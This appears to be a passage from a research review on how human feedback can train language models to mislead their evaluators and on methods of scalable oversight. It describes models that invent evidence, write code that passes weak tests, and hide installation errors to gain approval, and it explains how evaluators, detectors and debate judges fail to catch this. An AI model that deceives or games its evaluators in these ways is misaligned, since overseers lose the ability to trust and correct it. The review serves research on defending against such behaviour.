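The reading model invented evidence both before and after RLHF. Before RLHF, the evidence was sometimes nonsense or irrelevant to the answer, so evaluators could dismiss it. Afterwards, the model produced believable quotations and statistics. In one case it claimed that a change in academic publishing would increase publishers' funds, and supported this with invented figures about national economies. The evaluator agreed and cited the figures as a reason.

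The earlier model also contradicted itself, for instance by arguing first for one answer and then for the other, while the trained model argued consistently for its choice. The trained model's mistakes about cause and effect were subtler, and it could quote real sentences from the passage that seemed to support the wrong answer, so an evaluator who looked up a quotation would find it there.

In the programming task, the trained model's incorrect programs could pass all three to five tests that an evaluator wrote, while the earlier model's incorrect programs typically failed the first. Yet the trained model's programs were sometimes further from correct. In one example, its program passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests, compared with 58.3% for the earlier model's program, but the evaluator caught only the earlier model's error. The training reward was based on simple tests, the same kind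 people write when they have ten minutes.

The new programs were also harder to read. They had fewer functions and more complicated branches and loops, so evaluators relied more on tests. The model also made fewer of the mistakes that programmers look for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

Wen and colleagues tried to detect the incorrect programs by examining the model's internal calculations. The method they adapted had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had trained to write flawed code when it saw a trigger. On the RLHF model, it did little better than guessing. A method that detects deception deliberately trained into a model may therefore fail to detect errors that RLHF has made convincing.

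### Time or knowledge

Most people would need about 15 minutes to read 3,700 words, and the evaluators in the reading task had three minutes. The dataset's correct answers came from people who read without a time limit, so by the practical test in the first section, the evaluators failed mostly because they lacked time. The programmers used more than nine of their ten minutes on average, so they may have been short of time too.

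Wen and colleagues list as a limitation that they did not compare people of different ability. A trial to test the effect of the knowledge gap would give beginners and specialists the same answers and plenty of time, then measure whether RLHF increased the beginners' errors more than the specialists'. The evaluators in Wen and colleagues' study also judged answers only as correct or incorrect, and evaluators who give more detailed feedback might be harder to mislead.

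Both models were small even by 2024 standards and far less capable than current ones. A stronger model would answer more of these questions correctly, so it would have fewer opportunities to make convincing errors. But developers also give stronger models harder questions, so we can't infer from these results how often such errors occur in current systems.

### The missing passage

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll set out to build on this study and found problems in its code, which they describe in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They argued that the experiment was much more likely than ordinary training to reward misleading people, though they did not dispute that training on human feedback can do so.

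In the reading task, the reward models received only the question, the two answers and the model's argument. Without the passage, they could reward an argument for sounding right but couldn't check it. The model in training received the passage, but the code cut it off after a few hundred tokens. Chandna and colleagues used GPT-4o to check the shortened text, and it judged the text insufficient to answer the question in about 86 to 88% of cases. When they reran the original code, the trained models each gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. The starting model already answered B in 88.5% of cases. In effect, the model had learned to guess and then argue persuasively for its guess.

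They then gave the whole passage to both the model and the general reward model. They also replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, partly because it could read longer texts, and asked it to reason before answering.

| Reading task with the general reward model | Correct before RLHF | Correct after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Original experiment | About 52% | About 50% |
| Full passage, newer model and reasoning first | 49% | 72% |

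With these changes, RLHF made the model much more accurate. To isolate the effect of the passage, Chandna and colleagues kept the newer model and new prompts but hid the passage again. Accuracy fell back to little better than chance, so the passage was essential for learning to answer correctly. But the reward hacking in the original experiment, which they define as reward rising while accuracy falls, did not return. Changing the model or the prompts was enough to remove it, which weakens their claim that the missing text was entirely responsible. Their definition also excludes runs in which approval rises and accuracy stays flat.

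Wen and colleagues replied that the flaws in the reward models were part of the design, because real evaluators often have limited information. This is a reasonable defence of the reward models, since few people read a long document to check one answer. It is less convincing for the model being trained, which also lacked the text it was supposed to answer questions about. The original report mentioned neither limitation and described its training setup as standard.

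The objections to the programming result are less serious. The experiment's code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited each program to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable programs. Chandna and colleagues did not retrain the programming model or repeat the human trials for either task. The finding that evaluators accepted more wrong answers from these models still stands, but we have much less reason to expect the same effect in a well-built training process.

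These results fit the calculation at the end of the first section, because the model could not answer most of the reading questions from the shortened passages, and the reward model could not check its answers. With the full text, the model could often find the right answer and the reward model could recognise it. But in the original reading experiment, the human evaluators had the whole passage and the model had been trained with only a fragment, so the experiment did not test a model that knew more than its evaluators.

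### Rewarding what the evaluator infers

The paper by Lang and colleagues provides a mathematical model of an evaluator who sees only part of what happened. The evaluator fills in the rest from beliefs and rewards the result. Let $s$ stand for everything that happened, $o(s)$ for what the evaluator saw, and $G(s)$ for true quality. The evaluator's belief $B(s' \mid o)$ is the probability they give to each possible course of events $s'$ after seeing $o$. Approval is then the average quality of the events the evaluator considers possible:

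$$G_{\text{obs}}(s) = \sum_{s'} B(s' \mid o(s))\, G(s')$$

The evaluator wants the right things and calculates correctly, but may be wrong about what happened. With unlimited comparisons, ordinary RLHF finds the behaviour with the highest average $G_{\text{obs}}$, which may not be the one with the highest average $G$.

For each course of events, the overestimate $E^+$ is the amount by which approval exceeds true quality, or zero if it doesn't. The underestimate $E^-$ is the amount by which approval falls short, or zero. The paper uses these to define two failures, in each case by comparison with the truly best behaviour:

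- Deceptive inflation: the model earns more approval, and evaluators overestimate it more on average.
- Overjustification: evaluators underestimate the model less on average, but its true quality is lower. It gives up quality to make a better impression.

Lang and colleagues prove that if RLHF's favourite behaviour is not truly the best, and the best is not among RLHF's favourites, at least one of these failures must occur. The proof assumes that the same events always look the same to the evaluator. It follows from the fact that for any behaviour

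$$\text{average approval} - \text{average true quality} = \overline{E}^{+} - \overline{E}^{-}$$

where the bars denote averages. Compared with the best behaviour, RLHF's favourite has higher approval and lower true quality, so the left side is larger. The right side must be larger too, which means that overestimates grew or underestimates shrank. Growth in overestimates, together with higher approval, is deceptive inflation. A fall in underestimates, together with lower quality, is overjustification.

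### Hiding an error message

The paper's main example is the software assistant from the first section, which can hide error messages. The assistant has to install a graphics driver and then CUDA, a package that lets programs use the graphics chip for calculations. Installing the driver and stopping there is worth 1 point, and installing both is worth 11. If the CUDA installation fails openly, the total is −4. If the assistant hides the error, the total is −5, because the user dislikes hidden failures more than open ones.

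Suppose CUDA installs successfully half the time. If CUDA doesn't appear in the log, the evaluator thinks there is a 50% chance that the assistant hid a failure and a 50% chance that it never tried to install CUDA. The evaluator therefore values this log at 0.5 × (−5) + 0.5 × 1 = −2 points. A failure visible in the log gets −4 points, so the assistant gains approval by hiding its errors.

| Behaviour | True quality | Approval at 50% suspicion | Approval at 90% suspicion |
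|---|---|---|---|
| Install only the driver | 1 | −2 | −4.4 |
| Try CUDA and show any error | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Try CUDA and hide any error | 3 | 4.5 | 3.3 |

At 50% suspicion, RLHF trains the model to hide errors. Hiding them gets 4.5 points of approval but is worth only 3, so the evaluator overestimates it by 1.5 points on average. At 90% suspicion, a silent log looks worse to the evaluator than an open failure, so RLHF favours the honest behaviour.

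If hiding a failure carries an extra penalty of $r$ points, the assistant gains from hiding errors whenever the evaluator's suspicion is below $5/(5+r)$. With $r = 1$ this threshold is 83%, so an evaluator can think a hidden failure much more likely than not and still reward the assistant for hiding it. When Lang and colleagues simulated the training, the assistant changed its behaviour at the predicted threshold.

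Greater suspicion does not always help. Suppose CUDA installs successfully only 10% of the time. Trying to install it is then worth −2.5 points on average, while installing only the driver is worth 1 point, so the assistant should stop after the driver. But at 90% suspicion, stopping there looks like a hidden failure and gets −4.4 points of approval. RLHF therefore teaches the assistant to attempt the CUDA installation anyway, because a visible failure shows that it isn't hiding one. This behavior, called overjustification, reduces true quality by 3.5 points.

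### Paying to look good

Lang and colleagues also compare overjustification to a doctoral student spending an entire hour-long meeting with an adviser describing last week's work. The student could cover that work in 15 minutes and spend the rest of the time planning. With the longer description, the adviser learns more about what the student did, but the student gets no help with what to do next.

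In the paper's other software example, an assistant has installed the programming language Python and can also install NumPy, a package for numerical work. By default, NumPy appears in the log only if its installation fails. If it doesn't appear, the assistant may have installed it or may not have tried. The assistant can prove that it installed NumPy by printing a long log, but the user would prefer not to see one.

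Suppose Python alone is worth 1 point, a quiet installation of NumPy brings the total to 6, a success with a long log brings it to 5, and a failure brings it to 0. NumPy installs successfully half the time. The best choice is a quiet attempt, which is worth 3 points on average. But if the evaluator thinks a silent log has only a 10% chance of meaning success, they value it at 1.5 points. A quiet attempt then earns only 0.75 points of approval on average, while an attempt with a long log earns 2.5. RLHF therefore trains the model to produce the long log, which lowers true quality by half a point on average.

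A more trusting evaluator causes a different problem. If the evaluator thinks there is a 90% chance that silence means success, a silent log looks worth 5.5 points. Only an attempt can produce a visible failure, so the assistant learns to get those points every time by not trying.

In both software examples, the evaluator's beliefs stay fixed while training changes the assistant. Lang and colleagues show that if evaluators always knew exactly how the model behaved and reasoned perfectly about the consequences, average approval would equal average true quality, even if evaluators saw nothing. An evaluator who knew that the assistant always tried to install CUDA and always hid errors would understand that a silent log meant failure. Real evaluators don't have this knowledge, and it would become outdated whenever the model changed.

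### What knowing the evaluator's beliefs can fix

Developers might do better if they knew what evaluators believed and allowed for it when interpreting their feedback. Lang and colleagues tried this on four versions of the two software examples, with a simulated evaluator whose exact beliefs were supplied to the training software. Ordinary RLHF found the best behaviour in none of the four, and RLHF corrected for the evaluator's beliefs found it in three.

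The corrected version failed in the main example. At 50% suspicion, the assistant still learned to hide errors because the feedback did not contain enough information to prevent it. When CUDA installs successfully, the log looks the same whether or not the assistant was prepared to hide an error. If the evaluator considers these two possibilities equally likely, the feedback reflects only their average value.

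| | Success, would have shown an error | Success, would have hidden an error | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the user actually wants | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| Another set of values that fits the feedback | 1 | 21 | 11 |

A learning system that settled on the second row would hide errors, and further comparisons of the same kind would never correct it. Lang and colleagues use the term "ambiguity" for what the feedback leaves undetermined. They write it as $\ker \mathbf{B} \cap \operatorname{im} \boldsymbol{\Gamma}$, the set of changes to the values of events that some reward could produce but that average to zero under the evaluator's beliefs, whatever the evaluator sees. Perfect knowledge of those beliefs recovers true quality only if this set contains nothing but zero, as it does in the NumPy example. The theory predicted some ambiguity in one of the other successful cases, and Lang and colleagues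 attribute that success to luck.

Where there is no ambiguity, they prove that small enough mistakes about the evaluator's beliefs lead to only small mistakes about true quality. This is more encouraging than the 2022 result in the first section, where tiny errors in a model of the evaluator could lead to large errors in the inferred reward. But how small the mistakes must be depends on the problem. If evaluators' beliefs barely distinguish two possibilities, a slight mistake about those beliefs can still cause a large mistake about true quality.

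Writing down such beliefs for a real task would be extremely difficult, because an evaluator watching an assistant work on a computer doesn't assign a probability to every possible state of the machine. The paper acknowledges this and suggests that a practical version should describe beliefs about the features of events that people care about.

### Beliefs about features

Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, develop this suggestion. They treat each course of events as a list of features, such as whether a proof is correct or a robot holds a ball. True quality adds up the features, each multiplied by how much the evaluator values it:

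$$G(\xi) = \sum_{\omega} \lambda_\omega(\xi)\, R(\omega) \qquad\qquad G_{\mathcal{O}}(o) = \sum_{\omega} \epsilon_\omega(o)\, R(\omega)$$

Here $\xi$ is what happened, $\lambda_\omega(\xi)$ is the actual strength of feature $\omega$, and $R(\omega)$ is how much the evaluator values that feature. Approval, on the right, uses the same values but replaces $\lambda_\omega(\xi)$ with $\epsilon_\omega(o)$, the strength the evaluator believes the feature has after seeing $o$.

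In OpenAI's robot experiment, evaluators approved of a hand that was only in front of the ball because they believed it was holding the ball. A developer who knew this could conclude that people value holding the ball and reward that from then on. The feedback accurately reflected what the evaluators wanted, even though they were mistaken about what the robot had done.

To learn how much people value each feature of an answer, developers need feedback on cases where evaluators believe one feature is present and another is absent. Suppose people value correctness at 10 points and clear writing at 2, but on hard questions they assume that every clear answer is correct and every unclear one is wrong. They give a clear answer 12 points and an unclear one 0. Developers can't tell from these scores whether correctness is worth 10 points and clarity 2, or the other way round. On easier questions,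 people can recognise a clear answer that is wrong and give it 2 points. Developers can then infer that clarity is worth 2 points and correctness 10.

Lang and Forré prove a general version of this. If developers model the evaluator correctly, the feedback determines true quality as long as evaluators' beliefs cover enough combinations of features. They cover enough if every combination that can really occur can be written as a weighted sum of the beliefs evaluators hold after different observations.

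A developer who knows that people value correctness at 10 points can't work out from that which hard answers are correct. To reward the right answers, the developer also needs the real strengths $\lambda_\omega(\xi)$, which the theory assumes are known. For the robot hand, a simulator could supply them by recording the position of the ball. For a new mathematical proof, the developer would need to know whether the proof is correct, which the evaluator doesn't know. The method can recover people's values from their mistaken feedback, but the developer has to get the missing expertise from another source.

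Lang and Forré hope to obtain it from AI models. They prove that developers don't need the evaluator's exact list of features. A different list can work if a linear formula translates it into the evaluator's features in a way that respects the evaluator's beliefs. Large models may already represent such features internally, and researchers have had some success linking them to concepts people understand. Lang and Forré call their proposal preliminary, and their paper is theoretical and doesn't test whether it would work. The proposal would also require finding what a model knows about correctness and translating it into human terms, which is close to the problem ARC studied with the guarded vault.

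### From missing observations to missing expertise

The 2024 paper deals with evaluators who don't see everything. The 2025 paper adds evaluators who see everything but can't judge it, such as someone who can read all of an attempted proof but lacks the competence to check it.

The theorem about inflation and overjustification also applies to such people, because it doesn't restrict how evaluators form beliefs. Their beliefs can be mistaken even when nothing is hidden. Suppose a correct medical answer is worth 10 points, but an evaluator who has never heard of the condition thinks it is worth 5. A dangerous answer is worth −10, but the evaluator thinks it is worth 8. RLHF then trains the model to give the dangerous answer. The evaluator has read the whole answer but still overestimates it by 18 points, as could happen if part of it were hidden.

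Remedies for missing observations are harder to apply to missing expertise. Lang and colleagues suggest combining many cheap verdicts based on partial views with a few expensive ones based on full views. The equivalent for expertise is to have specialists check some of the answers. Anyone with access to a hidden log can read it, but specialist checks work only in subjects where some specialist knows enough to judge the answers.

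A lack of expertise can also be harder to describe than missing information. If an error message was hidden from an evaluator, developers can ask what the evaluator assumed about it. But two people who don't understand a proof may misjudge it for different reasons, and neither may be able to say why. A correction based on one person's beliefs could make the other's feedback worse.

The 2024 model also leaves out much of what happened in the reading experiment. In that model, the evaluator's observations depend only on the state of the world, not directly on what the AI system says about it. Lang and colleagues set aside the case of an assistant that manages someone's money and falsely reports that it is growing. The programming task fits the model better, because evaluators saw the results of a few tests and had to infer the rest. In the reading task, much of what the evaluators believed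 came from the AI system's own argument.

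## Giving the evaluator help from other models, trials from 2022 to 2026

A second AI model may be able to help an evaluator who lacks expertise by pointing out mistakes in an answer, replying to questions about it or arguing for the opposite conclusion. Researchers call these methods scalable oversight, because they hope the help will improve along with the models that people have to judge. The help has to make evaluators better at telling good answers from bad ones, even when the model knows far more than they do. In trials since 2022, it has worked fairly well for evaluators who lacked time or had not seen the source text, but results have been much less encouraging for those who lacked expertise.

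### How to test whether help works

In 2021, Cotra proposed a test she called sandwiching, in which researchers choose a task where a model is more capable than ordinary people but less capable than specialists. The ordinary people try to get reliable work out of the model without consulting specialists or anything they have written. The specialists check the results only at the end. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of medical advice. A language model has absorbed a great deal of both medical research and nonsense, and a group without clinicians would have to get only the sound advice out of it. A method that passes such tests might also work where no specialist exists.

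Researchers can also compare evaluators' verdicts with outcomes, for instance by running a program. In a 2024 talk, *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Jan Leike, formerly of OpenAI, pointed out that sandwiching stops working when nobody knows more than the model, and that nobody would want to check outcomes by letting an agent take actions that might harm someone. He suggested planting a flaw in an answer and checking whether evaluators notice it. The altered answer is almost certainly worse than the original, so this works even if nobody knows how good the original was. But planted flaws may not resemble the mistakes models make.

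A trial also needs to compare the assisted evaluator with one who accepts everything the model says. If the model is right 75% of the time, the evaluator who accepts everything will score 75% without catching any errors. Help has improved the assisted evaluator's judgement only if they score higher than that.

### Written critiques

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues trained a model at OpenAI to criticise summaries, including its own. Evaluators received a passage of roughly 1,500 to 2,900 words with a summary of one aspect of it, and listed every fault they could find in the summary. Some evaluators also saw up to eight critiques from the model. Some summaries contained a flaw that a person had inserted and tried to make hard to detect.

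Evaluators found the planted flaw 27% of the time without help and 45% of the time with it. With help, they also found fault with 78% of the model's own summaries, up from 54%, and their average rating fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7. To check whether evaluators were simply accepting bogus criticisms, the researchers asked the people who had written the misleading summaries to judge them. The writers considered 71% of the criticisms valid when evaluators had help and 73% when they did not.

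Even with help, evaluators missed more than half of the planted flaws. They had the passage and no time limit, so a patient reader could have found nearly all the flaws. The critic had learned from criticisms written by the same pool of evaluators, and Saunders and colleagues describe the method as a way to make those evaluators more careful. The trial therefore shows that critiques can make up for limited attention, but it does not test whether they help when evaluators lack the knowledge to judge the answer.

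The researchers also compared models of different sizes. Larger models wrote summaries that were harder to fault, but their ability to criticise their own summaries improved faster. However, larger models did not clearly narrow the gap between recognising that an answer was flawed and explaining the flaw. A model could often classify an answer as bad without writing a criticism that would convince a person, and an evaluator who relies on written critiques would miss those cases.

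In his talk, Leike described a later attempt at OpenAI that used computer code. People inserted bugs into ChatGPT's answers to coding questions, and the researchers trained a critic to find them. The critic missed far fewer bugs than ChatGPT did. The researchers then asked people to tell working programs from faulty ones without running them. People with the critic did better on average, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance, and Leike's verdict was "a resounding 'maybe'". Finding a bug helps the evaluator only if they can tell that the bug is real.

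### Questioning an unreliable assistant

Bowman and colleagues at Anthropic tried a simpler form of help and let people talk to a chatbot. One group answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a collection of exam questions in subjects such as law and medicine. Another group answered questions about stories from QuALITY, described in the previous section, and had five minutes for each story of about 5,000 words. Each person worked on 100 questions with the chatbot and another 100 without it.

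| | Exam questions | Stories, five minutes |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| Assistant alone, best result | 66% | 67% |
| People with the assistant | 75% | 77% |
| Specialists or unhurried readers (published estimates) | 90% | 94% |

People working with the assistant did better than either people or the assistant alone. They learned to ask for separate facts before an answer, and to restart the conversation to see whether the assistant would contradict itself. For the stories, they asked for quotations they could look up.

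The test was easier than real oversight in one respect, because participants saw the correct answer after every question and could learn when to trust the assistant. The results also come from only four people per task. The researchers excluded a fifth person from each group who scored so well without help (84% and 89%) that there was no knowledge gap for the assistant to fill. On the exam questions, the assistant raised people's average confidence from 54% to 80%, more than it raised their accuracy.

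In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) returned to the transcripts to find out why the method had worked. On the exam questions, participants sent an average of 4.5 messages before a correct answer and 5.6 before a wrong one, and they did best when they sent none. A repeat of the experiment with a stronger model showed the same pattern. Recchia and colleagues suspect that participants answered the questions they knew and accepted the assistant's answer on the rest. The pattern doesn't prove this, because harder questions also lead to longer conversations.

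A rough calculation suggests that this strategy could explain the entire gain. Suppose people know the answers to 43% of the questions and guess among four choices on the rest. They will score 57%, as the participants did. If they instead accept the assistant's answers on the questions they don't know, and 57% of those answers are right (the assistant's accuracy when the researchers simply asked it each question), they will score 75%, again matching the participants, without detecting any false claims. The calculation assumes that people can tell exactly which answers they know and that the assistant is no less accurate on the questions they don't know, and probably neither assumption is quite true.

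If this is the explanation, the benefit came from things that people knew and the assistant didn't, so it will shrink as models improve. Once a model knows everything its evaluator knows and is right 95% of the time, an evaluator using this strategy will also be right 95% of the time and will catch none of the remaining errors.

Recchia and colleagues found no such pattern for the stories. Participants could not have known those answers beforehand, so their improvement is better evidence that they checked what the assistant told them. But they could check it only because they had the story in front of them.

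### Sixteen hours of research

Recchia and colleagues ran two trials of their own. In the first, 192 people answered difficult questions with two possible answers after talking to GPT-3.5. The model alone was right 75% of the time, while people who talked to it were right only 69%. A second group also read arguments the model had written for each answer, and scored 73%.

The main trial comes closer than any of the earlier ones to a real knowledge gap. It used 48 questions about contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and translation from Lojban, an invented language. The researchers hired 106 freelancers, most of whom had no expertise in these subjects. For each question, the freelancers went through the same steps:

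1. They stated how likely they thought each of the two answers was.
2. They read GPT-4's answer and its reasons, knowing that it was right "most of the time, but not all of the time". Half of them also received questions to investigate, which GPT-4 had written to help them check that particular answer.
3. They revised their estimate, researched the question online for about 20 minutes without using AI, and gave a final estimate.

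The freelancers who received the extra guidance were right 73% of the time and the others 74%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. GPT-4's answers were right 75% of the time. After about 16 hours of research each, the freelancers were therefore no more accurate than someone who accepted every GPT-4 answer without checking it.

On average, people were more confident in GPT-4's answer after their research than before it, even when the answer was wrong. Their confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones, so they had some ability to tell them apart, but not enough to reject the wrong ones reliably. Many had looked for something that contradicted the answer and, when they didn't find it, took that as support. One wrote, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided".

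The guidance came from the same model that had made the mistakes. Specialists reviewed the suggested questions for the 12 answers that GPT-4 got wrong and thought only 39% of the questions would lead a non-specialist towards the truth. Some of those would have taken far longer than 20 minutes to investigate.

Recchia and colleagues caution that their results provide little evidence about more elaborate methods. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and a newer model might write much better guidance. It would also make fewer mistakes, and those would probably be harder to find. The researchers knew of no published trial in which any method had made human judges more accurate than simply reading a leading model's preferred answer did.

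### Two advisers who disagree

Debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, is the most widely studied of the more elaborate methods. Two models argue for opposite answers, and a judge who knows less than they do decides between them. A model that makes a false claim risks having its opponent expose it, so the judge doesn't have to find the mistake alone. The proposal depends on lies being harder to defend than to refute.

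*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) tested debate with people in all the roles, including twelve members of New York University's debating team. The debaters had read a science fiction story from QuALITY. The judge had not, and saw only the debaters' arguments and the short quotations they chose, which software marked as genuine. For comparison, other judges took part in what researchers call consultancy, questioning a single adviser who defended the wrong answer half the time. Other sessions used GPT-4 in place of the human debaters and advisers.

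*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar trial in which models did all the arguing. The human and model judges again had no access to the story.

| Who argued, and who judged | Debate | Single adviser | No help |
|---|---|---|---|
| People argued, people judged (Michael and colleagues) | 84% | 74% | not measured |
| GPT-4 argued, people judged (Michael and colleagues) | 78% | 80% | not measured |
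| GPT-4 Turbo argued, people judged (Khan and colleagues) | 88% | 78% | 60% |
| GPT-4 Turbo argued, models judged (Khan and colleagues) | 76% | 54% | 48% |

Michael and colleagues also scored judges on their confidence. A judge who gave the correct answer a probability $p$ and asked for $t$ further rounds scored $\log_2 p - 0.05t$, so one who gave both answers even odds and stopped at once would score −1. Judges averaged −0.89 in debates between people, but −1.24 with a single human adviser. The judges with an adviser were right 74% of the time, yet they would have scored better by ignoring the adviser and giving even odds. Even without the penalty for extra rounds, they would have averaged slightly below −1, because the scoring rule heavily penalizes confident wrong answers.

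When judges with a single human adviser made mistakes, 52% of the time it was partly because they failed to get the decisive passage out of a dishonest adviser. In a debate, the opponent can quote that passage. When judges of debates made mistakes, 46% of the time it was partly because the honest side failed to use its best evidence, which should happen less often with more capable debaters.

### What happens when arguments become more persuasive

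Khan and colleagues also tested what happens as debaters become better at winning. One model wrote up to 16 versions of each argument, and a second model picked the one a judge would probably find most convincing. With a single adviser, judges became less accurate, because the selection improved arguments for wrong answers more than arguments for right ones. In debates, judges became more accurate, because the side with the correct answer gained more.

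Selecting a single adviser's arguments by expected approval is close to naive human feedback, and the effect resembles what Wen and colleagues found after RLHF. The debate results are the best evidence so far that, with an opponent, selecting for approval can favour the truth. However, Khan and colleagues selected arguments and did not train the debaters on the verdicts. Their models had also already been through RLHF, which may have inclined them towards honesty.

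When GPT-4 argued for the wrong answer in the 2023 trial by Michael and colleagues, judges saw through it 87% of the time, compared with 60% for dishonest human advisers. Dishonest AI advisers are probably harder to detect now, since Hackenburg and colleagues found in June 2026 that AI systems were more persuasive than expert humans. Both sides of a debate can use this persuasive skill, so the finding alone doesn't count against debate. But greater persuasiveness makes a single adviser, such as a user's chatbot, more dangerous.

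### When the judge can read everything

The judge in these debates could not see the text, and genuine quotations supplied the parts that mattered. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that without the quotations, a dishonest debater could have invented a different story in which the wrong answer was correct, and the judge could not have known. A judge who lacks expertise has a different problem, because someone who knows no organic chemistry can read both arguments and every source they quote and still not know which reaction would occur.

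*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) varied the task and the capability gap between debaters and judges, all of them models. Debate was better than a single adviser assigned a side at random, but the researchers concede that such an adviser is easy to beat. When the stronger model could choose which answer to defend, judges followed its choice less often if it faced an opponent. They were less likely to accept its wrong answers, but also slightly less accurate when its answer was right. According to *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the same experiments showed that debate can do worse than letting the judge answer directly when judges have the debaters' material.

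Jiang and colleagues think weak judges need something other than a contest between advisers. In their method, two advisers look for the premise or step on which their disagreement depends, and either may change its position. The researchers tested this on 620 specialist-level multiple-choice questions to which two strong models had given different answers, one of them right. The judges were two much weaker models.

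| | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge without help | 19.6% |
| Debate | 49.2% |
| Independent arguments from both advisers | 57.0% |
| Disagreement resolution | 62.1% |
| The more accurate adviser on its own | 64.6% |

Disagreement resolution did much better than debate, but on average slightly worse than always accepting the more accurate adviser's answer. With GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 as advisers, it scored 56.5%, well below the better adviser's 64.4%. But with GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2, it scored 67.6%, slightly above the better adviser's 64.9%.

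The judge contributed very little to these scores. The advisers agreed in at least 96% of cases, and one of the judges, GPT-4o-mini, accepted 605 of the 607 answers they agreed on. Jiang and colleagues regard this as an advantage, since the method works almost as well with a weak judge as with a strong one. But a judge who accepts whatever the advisers agree on isn't overseeing them. If both advisers settle on the same wrong answer, which the researchers call an agreement trap, the method has no way to detect it. The researchers assume that the advisers are honest and competent.

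A model could also replace the human judge. Khan and colleagues found that people were better judges than models, but in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), models that imitated people with particular backgrounds reached 78.5% accuracy after debates, compared with 70.1% for the human judges. Better judges would make debate more useful, but someone must show that the judging model can be trusted on questions where people cannot check its verdicts.

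### Oversight as a contest between unequal players

Most trials compare one kind of help with another at a single level of capability. In 2025, Engels and colleagues studied how the chance of successful oversight changes as the capability gap between overseer and model grows. They treated oversight as a game between an overseer and a stronger model that may be trying to deceive it.

The Elo scale, which chess players use and which Khan and colleagues used to rate debaters, makes the difficulty concrete. If one player's rating is $d$ points below the other's, its chance of winning is

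$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{d/400}}$$

On the Elo scale, equal players each win half the time, an overseer rated 200 points below the model wins 24% of the time, and one rated 400 points below wins 9%. If a debate format or a good critic adds 200 points to the overseer's rating, an overseer who started 200 points behind has even odds, but one who started 400 points behind wins 24% of the time, and one who started 600 points behind wins 9%. Fixed help therefore only postpones the problem. For the overseer to keep up, the help must add more points as the model becomes stronger.

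These figures are illustrative, and real oversight need not follow the formula. For example, someone checking a sudoku can catch a wrong solution however strong the solver is, because the rules leave no way to cheat. Recchia and colleagues therefore want researchers to examine what advantages each method gives the overseer and whether those advantages last as models improve. Khan and colleagues found one that grew, as defending the truth helped debaters more when they were more persuasive. However, their judges knew equally little about the story throughout.

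### Learning more than the labels contain

A strong model might also learn the right lesson from evaluators who are partly wrong, without anyone helping them. Burns and colleagues at OpenAI tested this hope, called weak-to-strong generalisation, in 2023. They used a small model to stand in for the human evaluator, as Leike explains:

1. The small model learned a task from correct labels on half of the data.
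2. It then labelled the other half, making some mistakes.
3. A much larger model learned the task from these faulty labels.

The researchers compared the larger model with its small supervisor and with a copy of the larger model trained on correct labels. Suppose the small model is right 60% of the time, and the larger one would reach 90% with correct labels. If the larger model reaches 75% with the small model's faulty labels, it has made up half of the difference.

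A student can do better than its labels if the mistakes in them are random, since random mistakes mostly average out. But if the supervisor accepts whatever sounds confident, a capable student can learn to do the same, like the human simulator in the guarded vault example.

The larger models did better than their supervisors on a range of standard language tasks, even when their initial training had used about 10,000 times as much computing power. But they barely improved on their supervisors at predicting which of two answers people prefer, which is the job of a reward model. Leike took this as some evidence that RLHF "will not, in fact, scale". If human evaluators one day fall as far behind the models they judge as the small models were behind the larger ones, training on their preferences may leave much of a strong model's ability unused.

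He called this reasoning by analogy, since people may make different mistakes from small models, with patterns that are easier or harder to learn. He also thought that in 2024 people could usually still tell whether a chatbot's answer was good. The student was not trying to fool the small model, so the experiment measures wasted ability better than it measures deception.

### Breaking the check into steps

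Optimists about scalable oversight start from the idea that judging work is easier than doing it. If a model helps with the judging, its help is easier to judge than the original work, and another model can help people judge that help. Leike describes this process and expects each step to improve as models do. He thinks it only has to work for models slightly more capable than people, because such a model could take over research into supervising its successors, provided that people could trust its work.

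*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) works out mathematically when small checks are enough. A person questions one part of a model's argument at a time, accepts the conclusion after enough successful checks, and rejects it at the first failure. If a false conclusion always requires faults in at least a fifth of the steps, 14 checks of randomly chosen steps have a 4% chance of missing every fault. If the person wrongly fails a sound step 1% of the time, a sound argument still has an 87% chance of passing all 14 checks.

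Random checks are less useful when a single bad step can ruin the argument. If one step in 1,000 is bad, it would take about 3,000 random checks to reduce the chance of missing it to 5%, so reading the whole argument would be quicker. But a reader who wrongly rejects one sound step in 100 would almost always reject an argument made of 1,000 sound steps. The same difficulty arose with the plagiarised essay, where the overseer had to find one book in a library.

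The paper's guarantees also require a known limit on how often each check passes a false claim, whatever the model says. Checking a random entry in a conference timetable meets this requirement, since anyone can compare the entry with the room bookings. A check on one step of an argument about surgery usually doesn't, because the checker may know as little about the step as about the conclusion. Zhang and colleagues leave the limit to be established for each application, and their simulations used models in place of people. They also cite experiments from 2020 in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges caught some invalid arguments, but their verdicts on individual steps varied widely, and the combined result was unreliable.

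Helpers can also share the mistakes they are supposed to catch. Suppose a model gives 100 wrong answers, and an independent critic would notice 80 of them. A critic that shares the false beliefs behind 70 of the answers, and notices 80% of the other 30, will catch only 24. The evaluator sees no criticism of the remaining 76 and has more reason to approve them than if there were no critic. Saunders and colleagues trained one model both to write and to criticise, so that the critic would know whatever the writer knew. This helps the critic find flaws that the writer could recognise, but not errors that the writer believes to be true.

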